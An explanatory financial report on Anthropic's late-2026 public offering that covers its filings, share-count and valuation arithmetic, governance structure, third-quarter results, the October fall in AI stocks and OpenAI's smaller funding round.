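# Market conditions and investor doubts around Anthropic's public offering, October to December 2026

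## How a public offering works and what Anthropic filed

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Early that month, after technology stocks fell sharply, large investors resisted the $1.5 trillion valuation it was seeking, according to *Anthropic may need to cut IPO ambitions as investors balk* (Hürriyet Daily News, citing the Wall Street Journal). On 18 November the company set the price at $83 a share, which valued it at about the $1.5 trillion it had sought (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*).

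Until then Anthropic had raised money privately, from investment firms and business partners. On 28 May 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a "post-money" valuation of $965 billion, which includes the new cash. The investors had therefore valued the company at $900 billion before their investment. Of the $65 billion, $15 billion came from earlier commitments by hyperscalers, the few companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run the largest data centers. The round lifted Anthropic's valuation above that of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for the first time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026).

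### From the draft to the first trade

An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. US law generally forbids such a sale until the company has registered it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets. The investment banks that manage the sale, called underwriters, find buyers, recommend a price and distribute the shares.

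A company can begin the process confidentially by giving the SEC a draft of its registration document, Form S-1, and answering the staff's questions before competitors and the press can read its accounts. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June, four days after the funding round, that it had submitted such a draft. It did not give a number of shares or a price, and it said the offering would depend on market conditions. A confidential draft does not commit a company to an offering, and Anthropic described it as an option to go public.

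The company next files a public S-1, which consists mostly of the prospectus, a description of its business, risks, finances and plans for the money it raises. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that it gave outsiders their first largely audited view of a leading AI company's finances. The number of shares and the price are blank on the cover. Companies usually leave them blank in the first public version because the market can move before the sale, which may be weeks away.

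SEC staff then review the document. The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* explains that they check whether the company has disclosed what the rules require, but do not judge whether the shares are a good investment. Strauss and O'Reilly wanted the SEC to ask Anthropic for more disclosure. Over 40% of the company's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell it computing power, and Anthropic had not disclosed how much it pays each of them or earns through each.

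A company answers the staff and updates its figures by filing amended versions, each known as an S-1/A. Anthropic's first, on 2 November, added its third-quarter results. The second, on 10 November, filled in the blanks on the cover with 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. This range is a rough estimate by the company and its banks, and the final price can fall outside it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, kept the same range, and the company went above it the next day.

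Anthropic began its roadshow, the series of presentations in which a company and its banks pitch the offering to investors, on the day it published the price range (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range at $70 to $78 as Roadshow Begins*, 2026). A roadshow may start no sooner than 15 days after the company has made its S-1 and earlier drafts public, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a guide to the listing. Anthropic did so on 26 October and began its roadshow on 10 November, the earliest date allowed. On 6 November, four people familiar with investors' discussions had told Reuters that potential buyers doubted whether the roadshow could go ahead the following week, in a story carried by BNN Bloomberg as *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026). A company can postpone at this stage with few legal consequences because it has not yet sold any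 shares in the offering.

During the roadshow the banks collect orders, a process called bookbuilding. The order book lists how many shares each investor wants and at what price. Suppose a company wants to sell 10 million shares. Some investors order 4 million at up to $24 a share, others 8 million at up to $22, and others 10 million at up to $20. Total demand is then 4 million shares at $24, 12 million at $22, and 22 million at $20. Of these prices, $22 is the highest at which the whole offering sells, but the banks may still recommend $20.

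The company wants a high price, and the banks partly do too, because their fee is typically a percentage of it. But the banks also have to please the investors who buy from them, and those investors want a price low enough to leave room for a gain on the first day. The SEC's staff describe the resulting price as a negotiated estimate of what the company is worth. Investors' orders are only indications of interest until the registration takes effect. An investor who tells a reporter in early November that the price is too high may mean it, but is also a prospective buyer who would gain from a lower one.

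The company's managers and the underwriters set the number of shares and the price on the evening before trading starts, according to Kiplinger's *What Is an Initial Public Offering (IPO)?* The SEC must also declare the registration effective before any sale. The company requests this for a specific time, usually after the stock markets have closed on the day of pricing, according to freewritings.law's *What's the Deal* (2022). Both steps took place on 18 November for Anthropic. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq the next day, and Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the sale had closed.

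Once trading begins, buyers and sellers set the price, which can quickly rise above or fall below the offering price. Few shares are available at first because founders, employees and early investors have usually signed lock-up agreements that keep them from selling, typically for 180 days, and banks discourage their clients from reselling immediately. This scarcity can raise the price of a sought-after stock in its first days. The price can then fall when a lock-up ends and more shares can be sold.

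### From a share price to a valuation

A valuation is the exact, public price of one share multiplied by the number of shares, which depends on what one counts.

A hypothetical company has issued 100 shares, which sell at $10 each, so its issued shares are worth $1,000. Its employees also hold options, which are rights to buy 20 new shares at $5 each, and a lender holds a convertible note, a loan that turns into 15 new shares. If the employees use their options, they pay the company $100. The company could use that money to buy back 10 shares at the market price, so the options add a net 10 shares. The note adds 15, bringing the total to 125. At the same $10 share price, the company is now worth $1,250, or 25% more. This larger figure is called the fully diluted valuation.

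Fast-growing technology companies pay employees partly in promised shares, so the gap can be wide, and at Anthropic it was very wide. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) did the multiplication using the share counts from the amendment of 10 November. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (2026) repeated it with the final prospectus and added the notes that Amazon holds and some smaller obligations.

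| What the count includes | Shares | Price | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued shares (Bot Mutiny) | 13.09 billion | $78 | $1.02 trillion |
| Issued shares, options and promised employee shares (Bot Mutiny) | 15.93 billion | $78 | $1.24 trillion |
| Issued shares (Cape Fear Advisors) | 13.22 billion | $83 | $1.10 trillion |
| Fully diluted, with convertible notes (Cape Fear Advisors) | 18.14 billion | $83 | $1.51 trillion |

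Amazon's notes account for much of the difference between the two wider counts. Some of them became shares at the offering, and the rest can still convert into about 1.55 billion more. The count of issued shares also includes about 847 million that a subsidiary of Anthropic holds for a public benefit fund. Accountants disregard these shares, which lowers the value at $83 a share to about $1.03 trillion.

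So the $1.5 trillion in the headlines is a fully diluted figure. At the same share price, the issued shares alone are worth $1.1 trillion. Reporters seldom state which count they use. Bot Mutiny found published valuations from $1 trillion to $1.45 trillion for the same price range of $70 to $78, and FutureSearch, a forecasting service, traced the press figures of up to $1.4 trillion to the diluted count. Two investors who seem to disagree by $400 billion may therefore have the same share price in mind. The difference in counts doesn't resolve the puzzle of November, because the doubters and the headline writers were most likely both using the diluted count. To reach $1.5 trillion on issued shares, Anthropic would have needed a price of about $113, far above anything in its filings. But a change in the reported valuation is evidence of a change in mood only if the count stayed the same.

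Investors in private rounds usually count diluted shares, so the May figure of $965 billion is probably comparable with $1.51 trillion rather than with $1.10 trillion.

Investors also compare a company's valuation with its sales by using the revenue multiple, which is the valuation divided by yearly revenue. A fast-growing company's revenue from the past year is soon out of date, so many investors use run-rate revenue, which scales a recent period's revenue up to a full year, for example by multiplying one month's revenue by twelve. Anthropic's run-rate revenue passed $47 billion in May 2026. Investors that month valued the company at $965 billion, a little over 20 times its run-rate revenue.

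### What a Class A share carries

Public investors could buy Class A stock, which has one vote per share. Anthropic also has Class N stock, issued mainly to business partners, which carries the same economic rights but almost no voting rights. Seven of these partners, including Google and the chipmaker Nvidia, bought $26 billion of Class N stock alongside the offering, at the public price.

On the cover of the S-1, Anthropic calls its structure of capital and governance "novel", and most of the novelty concerns who controls the company. The seven co-founders own a limited liability company that holds a single share of Class F stock. That share has no claim on profits, but it carries 50.1% of the total vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, enough to outvote all other stockholders combined. These votes are separate from the founders' financial stake. Founders of many listed companies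 also hold shares with extra votes, but those shares are normally part of their financial stake, so they lose votes as they sell.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, holds the Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove most of the directors. The founders, with 50.1% of the general vote, elect the rest. A fifth class of stock, Class E, gives employees a vote on limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the full document that the founders would largely run the company as long as enough of them stay, and that they and the employees together could overrule the trust.

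Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests against both its stated public purpose and the interests of other people its conduct affects. That purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Buyers of Class A shares therefore get a stake in the company's economic value that they can sell, but no realistic way to change its course. Shareholders who think Anthropic spends too much can't replace its directors, as shareholders sometimes can at other companies. They can only sell or decline to buy, so the price they are willing to pay is a more important sign of doubt than usual.

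### Stock indexes and corrections

The price investors will pay for a new stock depends on the prices of existing ones. If comparable companies trade at 20 times revenue one month and 17 times the next, buyers will expect a lower valuation for the new company too. Investors usually measure such movements with a stock index, a single number that tracks the combined value of a fixed list of stocks. In most indexes, larger companies count for more. For example, if an index consisted of one company worth $900 and another worth $100, a 10% fall in the first and a 10% rise in the second would lower the index by 8%.

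The two indexes that matter most for Anthropic's offering are named after Nasdaq, the exchange where it listed. The Nasdaq Composite covers nearly all the stocks on that exchange, several thousand of them, and news reports that "the Nasdaq fell" usually refer to it. The Nasdaq 100 covers about a hundred of the largest non-financial companies there. Because larger companies count for more, a few very large ones, such as Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet, drive both indexes. These companies also supply Anthropic with chips and computing power, and several own part of it.

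A correction is a fall of at least 10% in an index from its recent high. An index that peaked at 20,000 points enters a correction when it closes at 18,000 or below, however long the fall took. The 10% threshold is a convention, and a fall of 9.9% costs investors almost as much.

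## How slower growth cut the expected valuation from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion

In August, six of Anthropic's backers told the Financial Times that they expected the company to list in October at a valuation of $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026). On 1 October, *Anthropic targets pre-Thanksgiving IPO launch, despite warning of AI's 'existential risks'* (Wheatley, 2026) still put the expected valuation at more than $2 trillion. In mid-October, an unnamed early backer told Fortune that he expected the offering to value the company at around $1.8 trillion and the shares then to trade at a valuation of $2.3 to $2.4 trillion, as reported in *An early Anthropic backer predicts a $2.4 trillion IPO pop, topping SpaceX* (Tully, 2026). SpaceX, which had made the largest public offering on record in June, was then worth about $2.03 trillion.

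Anthropic had not announced a target valuation. Its backers already own shares and gain from a high expected price, so their forecasts deserve as much skepticism as the complaints of buyers who want a low price. But some prospective buyers told Bloomberg that $1.8 to $2 trillion would be fair.

Bankers and investors reached such figures by applying a multiple to the revenue Anthropic projected for 2028, $190 billion to $200 billion, according to Wang in *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say*, an August Reuters report. A $2 trillion valuation is about ten times that projection. Investors often value fast-growing software companies on forecast revenue, but seldom on a forecast two years ahead.

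Investors also compared Anthropic with listed companies. In August, the data company Palantir traded at 53 times its expected 2026 revenue, and SpaceX and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare traded at 41.6 times. Anthropic's revenue was about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If its fourth-quarter revenue only matched the third quarter's, $2 trillion would be about 40 times its revenue for the year. That was in line with the companies investors had chosen for comparison, as long as those companies' share prices held. David Merkel of the investment firm Aleph Investments told Reuters that Anthropic could get a $2 trillion valuation but wondered whether it would stay there.

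### The briefing of 14 October

On 14 October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, met prospective investors at the company's San Francisco headquarters. Anthropic told them that it had third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, an adjusted profit, and positive cash flow. The investors left optimistic about growth and the path to profit, according to a Reuters report that Dina (2026) summarized in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*.

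A day later, Reuters published a less optimistic account, *Exclusive-Investors temper Anthropic IPO valuation expectations over revenue growth slowdown, sources say* (Vinn and Sen, 2026), in which four people said that some current and prospective investors were considering a lower valuation. Some of those at the briefing had discussed about $1.5 trillion. The Information's *Anthropic’s Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation* likewise reported that some attendees expected the company to restrain its valuation target. An investor can admire the company's results and still think $2 trillion is too much. The current investors' doubts also carry some weight because they had no incentive to talk the price down.

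Both figures circulated at the same time for a week or more. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Valuation Reports Range From $1.5 Trillion to $2 Trillion* (2026), published on 23 October, reported both the Reuters figure and Bloomberg's $1.8 to $2 trillion, and noted that neither was an announced term of the offering. By early November the valuation under discussion had settled at $1.4 to $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO Valuation Talks Drop to $1.3 Trillion* (2026), a digest of reports from Bloomberg and others.

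It is hard to say how much of this fall was due to the revenue figure. The expected valuation fell 25%, from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, but Anthropic's implied value on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, fell only about 4% on the news, according to Mowshowitz. He thought traders already knew the company had been through a difficult period. If he is right, the $2 trillion figure was partly out of date before the briefing began. Investors also had reasons for a lower price that applied to the whole industry. AI stocks were falling that week, and Vinn and Sen's sources were worried about the cost of financing AI in general.

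### The third-quarter results

The amended S-1 of 2 November included the full accounts for the quarter that ended on 30 September. The table uses the figures reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | about 144% | about 47% |
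| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Revenue was about twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier. But from the second quarter to the third, operating expenses rose by $6.9 billion while revenue rose by $5.4 billion, turning an operating profit into a loss. Anthropic mainly blamed computing power bought under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year deals. It also recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for a program that matches its employees' donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter.

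The adjusted margin excludes the donation charges and the shares Anthropic gives its staff. By this measure, the company kept 15 cents of each dollar of revenue, down from 19 cents. Because revenue was much higher, adjusted profit still rose slightly, to roughly $2.5 billion. Investors therefore had less reason to worry about the operating loss than the headline figure suggests, though expensive computing power had clearly reduced the margin.

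The third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion that Anthropic announced at its October briefing was 45% more than $11.6 billion, while the $17 billion in the later filing was 47% more. The October figure was most likely preliminary, since the quarter had ended only two weeks before. The final adjusted margin was 15%, up from the 11% Bloomberg had reported in October. The first public S-1, on 26 October, had no third-quarter accounts, and some critics accused Anthropic of hiding them. Mowshowitz thought this criticism unrealistic, because 26 days were too few to prepare full statements to the standard of an S-1. The final results were a little stronger than those that had lowered investors' expectations, but the expected valuation did not return to $2 trillion, which is another sign that slower revenue growth was only part of the problem.

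### A loss that used no cash

Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was $23.3 billion, about forty times its operating loss. Most of the net loss came from the convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares.

Suppose a lender gives a company $90 for a note that the lender can exchange for 15 shares. The shares are worth $6 each at the time, so the note is worth $90, and the company records $90 more in cash and $90 more in debt. Then investors become more optimistic and the share price rises to $10. The lender could now exchange the note for shares worth $150, so the note is worth at least $150.

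If the company carries the note at fair value, meaning the price it would sell for today, it has to raise the debt on its books from $90 to $150. Its cash and other assets have not changed, so the amount left for shareholders after debts falls by $60. The company reports that $60 as a loss, even though it has paid no money out.

When the lender converts, the company issues 15 new shares and removes the $150 debt from its books without paying any cash. The existing shareholders bear a cost, because they now share the company with someone who paid $6 each for shares worth $10. But a fully diluted valuation already counts those 15 shares, so an investor who also subtracted the accounting loss would count the same cost twice.

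If the share price instead fell from $10 to $8, the note would be worth $120 and the company would report a gain of $30. A company with many such notes can therefore report very large losses because investors value it more highly, and gains when they value it less.

Anthropic had a net loss of $80.5 billion in the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of it came from revaluing notes, most of them held by Amazon, according to filing figures in *Anthropic IPO Valuation Talks Drop to $1.3 Trillion*. Operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash over the same six months. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. The net loss was therefore a poor reason to doubt the company, and investors who asked for a lower price mostly pointed to slower growth.

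### What buyers would pay for each dollar of revenue

Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives a yearly figure of $68 billion. The table shows three valuations divided by that figure and by $195 billion, the middle of Anthropic's projection for 2028.

| Valuation | Multiple of third-quarter revenue times four | Multiple of projected 2028 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion | 29 | 10 |
| $1.5 trillion | 22 | 8 |
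| $1 trillion | 15 | 5 |

In May, private investors had paid a little over 20 times run-rate revenue. At a $2 trillion valuation, buyers would have paid a considerably higher multiple. The cut to $1.5 trillion brought the multiple back to slightly above May's level, for a company that was now larger but growing more slowly.

The revenue figure used affects the multiple as much as the share count affects the valuation. In August, Dina calculated that the same $2 trillion was 43 times revenue, using the $47 billion run rate from May, the latest that Anthropic had then disclosed. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* used July's run rate and got about 31. Anthropic also counts as revenue everything that customers spend on its models through cloud companies, and books those companies' share as a cost, while OpenAI counts only what it keeps. By OpenAI's method, Anthropic's revenue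 would be lower and its multiples higher.

### Why small changes in growth matter so much

At 144% growth a quarter, revenue becomes 2.44 times as large in three months and about 35 times as large in a year. Anthropic's revenue would have risen from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to about $410 billion in the same quarter of 2027, which no sensible investor can have counted on. At 47% growth a quarter, revenue becomes about 4.7 times as large in a year. Even this slower pace would take Anthropic from $17 billion to $79 billion a quarter by the autumn of 2027, a yearly rate of more than $300 billion and far above its own projection for 2028.

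Anthropic's projection therefore already assumed that growth would slow much further. The four quarters of 2028 are the sixth through ninth after the third quarter of 2026, so if revenue becomes *x* times as large each quarter, revenue in 2028 is $17 billion × (*x*⁶ + *x*⁷ + *x*⁸ + *x*⁹). To reach $195 billion, *x* has to be about 1.15, or growth of 15% a quarter. The next table applies the formula to other growth rates and values the company at ten times its 2028 revenue, the multiple implied by the $2 trillion valuation.

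| Growth per quarter | Revenue in 2028 | Valuation at ten times that revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $98 billion | $1.0 trillion |
| 10% | $140 billion | $1.4 trillion |
| 15% | $196 billion | $2.0 trillion |
| 20% | $272 billion | $2.7 trillion |

Lowering the assumed growth rate from 15% to 11% a quarter is enough to cut the valuation from $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion, because the difference compounds over six to nine quarters. Investors also pay a lower multiple for a company that grows more slowly, so the effect is larger in practice.

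### A loss of momentum or a weak quarter

Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, well above the 15% that the projection needed, but most of that growth had happened by July. Anthropic had disclosed a run rate of $65 billion for July, or about $5.4 billion in that month. Had revenue stayed at that level in August and September, the quarter would have come to about $16.3 billion, 40% more than the second quarter.

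The former Wall Street analyst Henry Blodget made this argument the day after the briefing in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* (2026). He estimated from the July figure that revenue had grown only modestly in August and September. He also noticed that Anthropic had not given investors a run rate based on September, and suspected the company did not find the figure impressive enough.

The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn published a more exact estimate by the blog ZeroHedge. If $65 billion was July's revenue times twelve, revenue grew by about 3.4% a month after that, according to 赵 in *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”*. If it was the annualized pace on the last day of July, July's revenue was lower, which left more for August and September, and growth was up to 6.6% a month. Either rate is a steep fall from about 33% a month between the end of 2025 and July.

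Both estimates depend on very little data. Growth of 3.4% a month is about 10.5% a quarter, which gives a valuation of about $1.45 trillion by the method of the last table. Growth of 6.6% a month gives about $2.9 trillion. Even the correction from $16.8 billion to $17 billion raises the lower estimate to a little over 4% a month, and the valuation to about $1.8 trillion. Two months of estimated growth are a poor basis for pricing a company on projections to the end of 2028, but investors had to assume some rate, and the third-quarter figures were consistent with nearly any valuation under discussion.

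Those who thought Anthropic's loss of momentum would last could cite falling prices. AI companies charge business customers by the token, a fragment of text a few letters long, and an index of Anthropic's token prices had fallen to its lowest level yet. Data from the payments company Ramp showed that businesses were using more AI but their spending on it was flat at best, because cheaper open models were taking a larger share. Blodget also thought that some companies were switching to cheaper Chinese models. If prices keep falling faster than use grows, revenue can stall even as use rises. Anthropic would then struggle to meet its $895 billion of spending commitments.

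The amended filing supports this view only slightly. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million. Without them, and with the same usage, growth would have been about 52% instead of 47%. They can't explain much of the fall from 144%, though they may be the start of a trend.

Mowshowitz disagreed and expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. He said that customers disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, that Anthropic's stronger model, Fable, had problems over user data retention, and that OpenAI had released an impressive rival, Astra. A company can recover from such a setback with its next model. He also mentioned claims that customers use less AI in the summer quarter. Blodget agreed that August tends to be slow, but he found such a sharp seasonal dip odd for so young a product and thought September should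 have made up for it.

A shortage of computing power is a third possible cause of a temporary dip. A company that cannot serve all its customers grows more slowly than demand for its product, which Blodget called "a high-quality problem". Anthropic's purchases of costly short-term capacity fit this explanation, since a company with idle machines would not need to buy more. But if customers had been turning away from Claude, as Mowshowitz's account has it, Anthropic should have had computing power to spare, unless it needed the extra capacity to train new models.

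One weak quarter is the better-supported explanation for the summer, because it rests on specific causes that Anthropic could fix. The case for a lasting slowdown is stronger for the months that follow, since a better model does not stop competitors from cutting prices. ZeroHedge estimated that Anthropic needed to grow 10% to 13% a month in the fourth quarter to end the year at the run rate of more than $100 billion that investors had expected. October revenue would be the first test, and Anthropic had left that figure blank in its 2 November filing.

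## The October fall in AI stocks and OpenAI's smaller funding round

Anthropic's slower growth gave investors a reason to pay less for the company. In the same weeks, the listed companies they had used to justify a $2 trillion valuation also lost value, and OpenAI had trouble raising the money it wanted.

### From the record to the end of October

On 6 October the Nasdaq Composite closed at 27,599.79, its second record in two days, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026). Lisa Su, chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, had said that demand for computing power still exceeded supply, and Nvidia was approaching a market value of $6 trillion. Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi of the bank UBS was still confident about AI but said that fewer stocks were driving the rally.

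The table shows how far the index then fell. The levels for 16 and 28 October are calculated from the changes that news agencies reported for later days.

| Close | Nasdaq Composite | Below the record |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | 27,600 | |
| 16 October | 26,140 | 5.3% |
| 22 October | 26,009 | 5.8% |
| 28 October | 26,550 | 3.8% |
| 29 October | 26,185 | 5.1% |
| 30 October | 25,437 | 7.8% |

On 22 October the index lost 2.6%. Meta fell about 7% that day even though its revenue beat expectations, and its spending plans made investors worry about how the industry would finance its data centers, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as AI spending jitters spark tech sell-off* (2026). CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, lost more than 10%. SpaceX, which investors had compared with Anthropic, lost more than 9%.

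Prices recovered somewhat until Alphabet reported its results. Its shares fell more than 12% on 29 October, their worst day on record. Intel and Amazon disappointed investors that evening, and on 30 October the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.9%. The Nasdaq 100, which gives the largest companies even more weight, fell 3.5% to 28,384.85. During the day it was briefly in a correction, a fall of at least 10% from a recent high, according to CFi.CN's *美国股市* (2026). It closed about 9% below its 6 October level of 31,224.47 (dpa-AFX, *Aktien New York Schluss*, 2026). Its companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value in one day, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026). The Composite did not enter a correction until 5 November, after the midterm elections.

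Most other stocks held up well. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, ended October only 3.1% below its record. Investors sold the stocks they would compare Anthropic with, and the information technology and communication services sectors, the latter of which includes Alphabet and Meta, did not rise that month. All the other sectors did.

Even so, the wider market's decline can't explain most of the fall in Anthropic's expected valuation. When Reuters reported on 15 October that investors were discussing $1.5 trillion, 25% below $2 trillion, the Nasdaq Composite was only about 3% below its record. The index lost almost 5% more by the end of the month. An equal fall would have taken Anthropic from $1.5 trillion to about $1.43 trillion, within the range under discussion in early November. Some AI stocks did fall much further than the index. Chipmakers' shares lost more than 15% over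 the month, according to Times of Oman's *Wall Street tumbles as AI spending concerns trigger tech selloff* (2026).

### Doubts about spending

Investors mainly doubted that data centers would earn enough to justify their cost. By Quiroz-Gutierrez's count, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX planned capital spending of up to $828 billion in 2026 on data centers, chips and other long-lived assets. In the third quarter, all of them except Microsoft had negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more on such assets than their operations brought in.

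Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion, partly because of a European fine and a large bill for inventory. Amazon's was minus $42.4 billion over twelve months, according to AP's *Why Wall Street tumbled to its worst day since June* (2026). CFi.CN also described a worry that AI might be hurting the older businesses that pay for these investments.

*OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026), on the hedge fund site HedgeCo.Net, makes a seemingly opposite complaint, that several large technology companies had announced capital spending figures or forecasts below analysts' estimates. Those companies' shareholders might welcome the restraint, but it is bad news for their chip suppliers.

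A chip supplier's shares can fall sharply while its sales are still rising if a customer's spending grows less than investors expected. Suppose a cloud company spends $100 billion this year, half of it on one supplier's chips. Investors expect it to spend $150 billion next year, which would bring the supplier $75 billion. The cloud company then announces $130 billion. Its spending is still growing by 30%, but the supplier can now expect only $65 billion, 13% less than before. If the supplier's only costs are $25 billion in fixed costs, such as chip design, its expected profit falls 20%, from $50 billion to $40 billion. Investors may also pay a lower multiple of that smaller profit.

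The real dependence is also large. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that about 65% of Google's third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment.

Actual spending only weakly supports this complaint, though analysts may have hoped for more. Fitzgerald found that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, a record and 84% more than a year earlier. Their combined forecast for 2026 fell only from $720–745 billion to $720–740 billion. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, while Meta raised the lower end of its range. Early comments about 2027 pointed to another large increase.

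Some of the companies selling AI hardware had other problems. Intel fell 28.6% on 30 October after a weak profit forecast, which it blamed partly on the personal computer market. Lam Research, which makes equipment for chip factories, had warned a week earlier that supply constraints would delay its shipments. Neither problem shows that customers wanted less AI hardware.

AP also reported concern that high interest rates would slow data center construction. A company with negative free cash flow has to borrow, sell shares or use its savings to keep building, so expensive credit can eventually reduce its chip orders. But the yield on ten-year US government bonds, a benchmark for other interest rates, fell from more than 5.3% in early October to 4.93% on 30 October. Rising government rates therefore did not cause the late October fall in AI stocks, though rates were still high and AI companies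 borrow at higher rates than the government.

### OpenAI's attempt to raise $30 billion

OpenAI had last raised money in March, $122 billion at a post-money valuation of $852 billion. In late September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would not go public in 2026. The company instead sought a "bridge round", a private sale of shares to fund it until a later offering. According to *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, it wanted at least $30 billion at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion, not counting the new money.

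Bloomberg's earlier report mentioned a valuation of $1.2 trillion for OpenAI. Some accounts say the company first sought $1.5 trillion, but Bloomberg's reports do not support that figure, which is probably in Singapore dollars. The Straits Times published a story on the earlier report at a web address containing the words "over 1.5 trillion valuation", and at the exchange rate the paper used in September, US$1.2 trillion was about S$1.54 trillion.

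Strong reported growth supported the request. Bloomberg had reported in August that OpenAI's run-rate revenue exceeded $40 billion, and in September one person told Bloomberg that it had grown 70% since July. *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026) gives a figure of about $70 billion, consistent with those two reports.

On 8 October, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was only $50 billion at the end of September. AI stocks fell on the report, two days after the Nasdaq set a record, according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. The difference from the earlier figure of $70 billion was largely due to accounting. The earlier figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, according to Axios in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*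 (2026), while the $50 billion excluded the partners' share.

The correction made OpenAI's stock look more expensive, although it did not take any money away from the company, because its partners would have kept their share under either method. A valuation of $1.4 trillion is 20 times revenue of $70 billion but 28 times revenue of $50 billion. An investor unwilling to pay more than 20 times revenue would have valued the company at no more than $1 trillion.

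OpenAI lowered the valuation by much less. On 22 October the figure under discussion moved to $1.25 trillion, about 11% below the original. Investors at this level usually see a company's accounts before they commit, so many of them probably knew the net figure. HedgeCo.Net's report, citing the Financial Times, says the $1.25 trillion includes the new money, while *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026) says it doesn't. With $20 billion of new money, the difference is less than 2%.

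### The smaller target and who invested

OpenAI's deadline for investors to commit was 30 October, the Nasdaq's worst day since June. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, writes that the Financial Times reported that day that OpenAI had cut its target to about $20 billion after some investors reduced their commitments as AI stocks fell. He named several of the backers but none of the investors who had cut back.

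Investors from the United Arab Emirates, including the state-backed fund MGX, were likely to contribute the most. CNBC reported that they were leading the round with the US investment firm Coatue. The venture capital firms Founders Fund, Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz also planned to take part. The deal would give OpenAI an option to lease new computing capacity in the Emirates' region. The round's largest backers may therefore have wanted a future customer as well as a financial return, which makes the price a less reliable measure of what the shares alone are worth.

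OpenAI also planned to offer shares to wealthy individuals later, at the same $1.25 trillion valuation, and to approach family offices, which manage rich families' money. These buyers could replace some of the money the large investors had withdrawn.

By early November, OpenAI had reportedly secured about $11 billion, a little over a third of its original target. Investors transferred the money on 6 November, according to Bloomberg's sources, and OpenAI could still raise up to $9 billion more.

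No later report shows that the round has grown. According to EconoTimes' *Investor Doubts Complicate OpenAI’s $20 Billion Financing Round* (2026), it was still incomplete on 1 December, and prospective investors were questioning OpenAI's valuation and how much more capital it would need. Pritchard, citing the Financial Times, wrote the next day that OpenAI had extended the round. On 4 December, International Business Times' *OpenAI is reportedly struggling to raise $20 billion* (2026) added that annualized revenue was reportedly 20% below the company's internal target. A change in how OpenAI counts its partners' sales can explain the October correction, but not a missed target.

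### What OpenAI's price implied for Anthropic

OpenAI is Anthropic's closest rival, and investors had just agreed on a price for it, so its funding round is a natural comparison. The comparison depends on how one counts revenue. The table uses the corrected valuation for OpenAI and the $1.5 trillion valuation under discussion for Anthropic.

| Company and method | Yearly revenue | Revenue multiple |
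|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, without partners' share | $50 billion | 25 |
| OpenAI, partner sales in full | $70 billion | 18 |
| Anthropic, partner sales in full | $68 billion | 22 |

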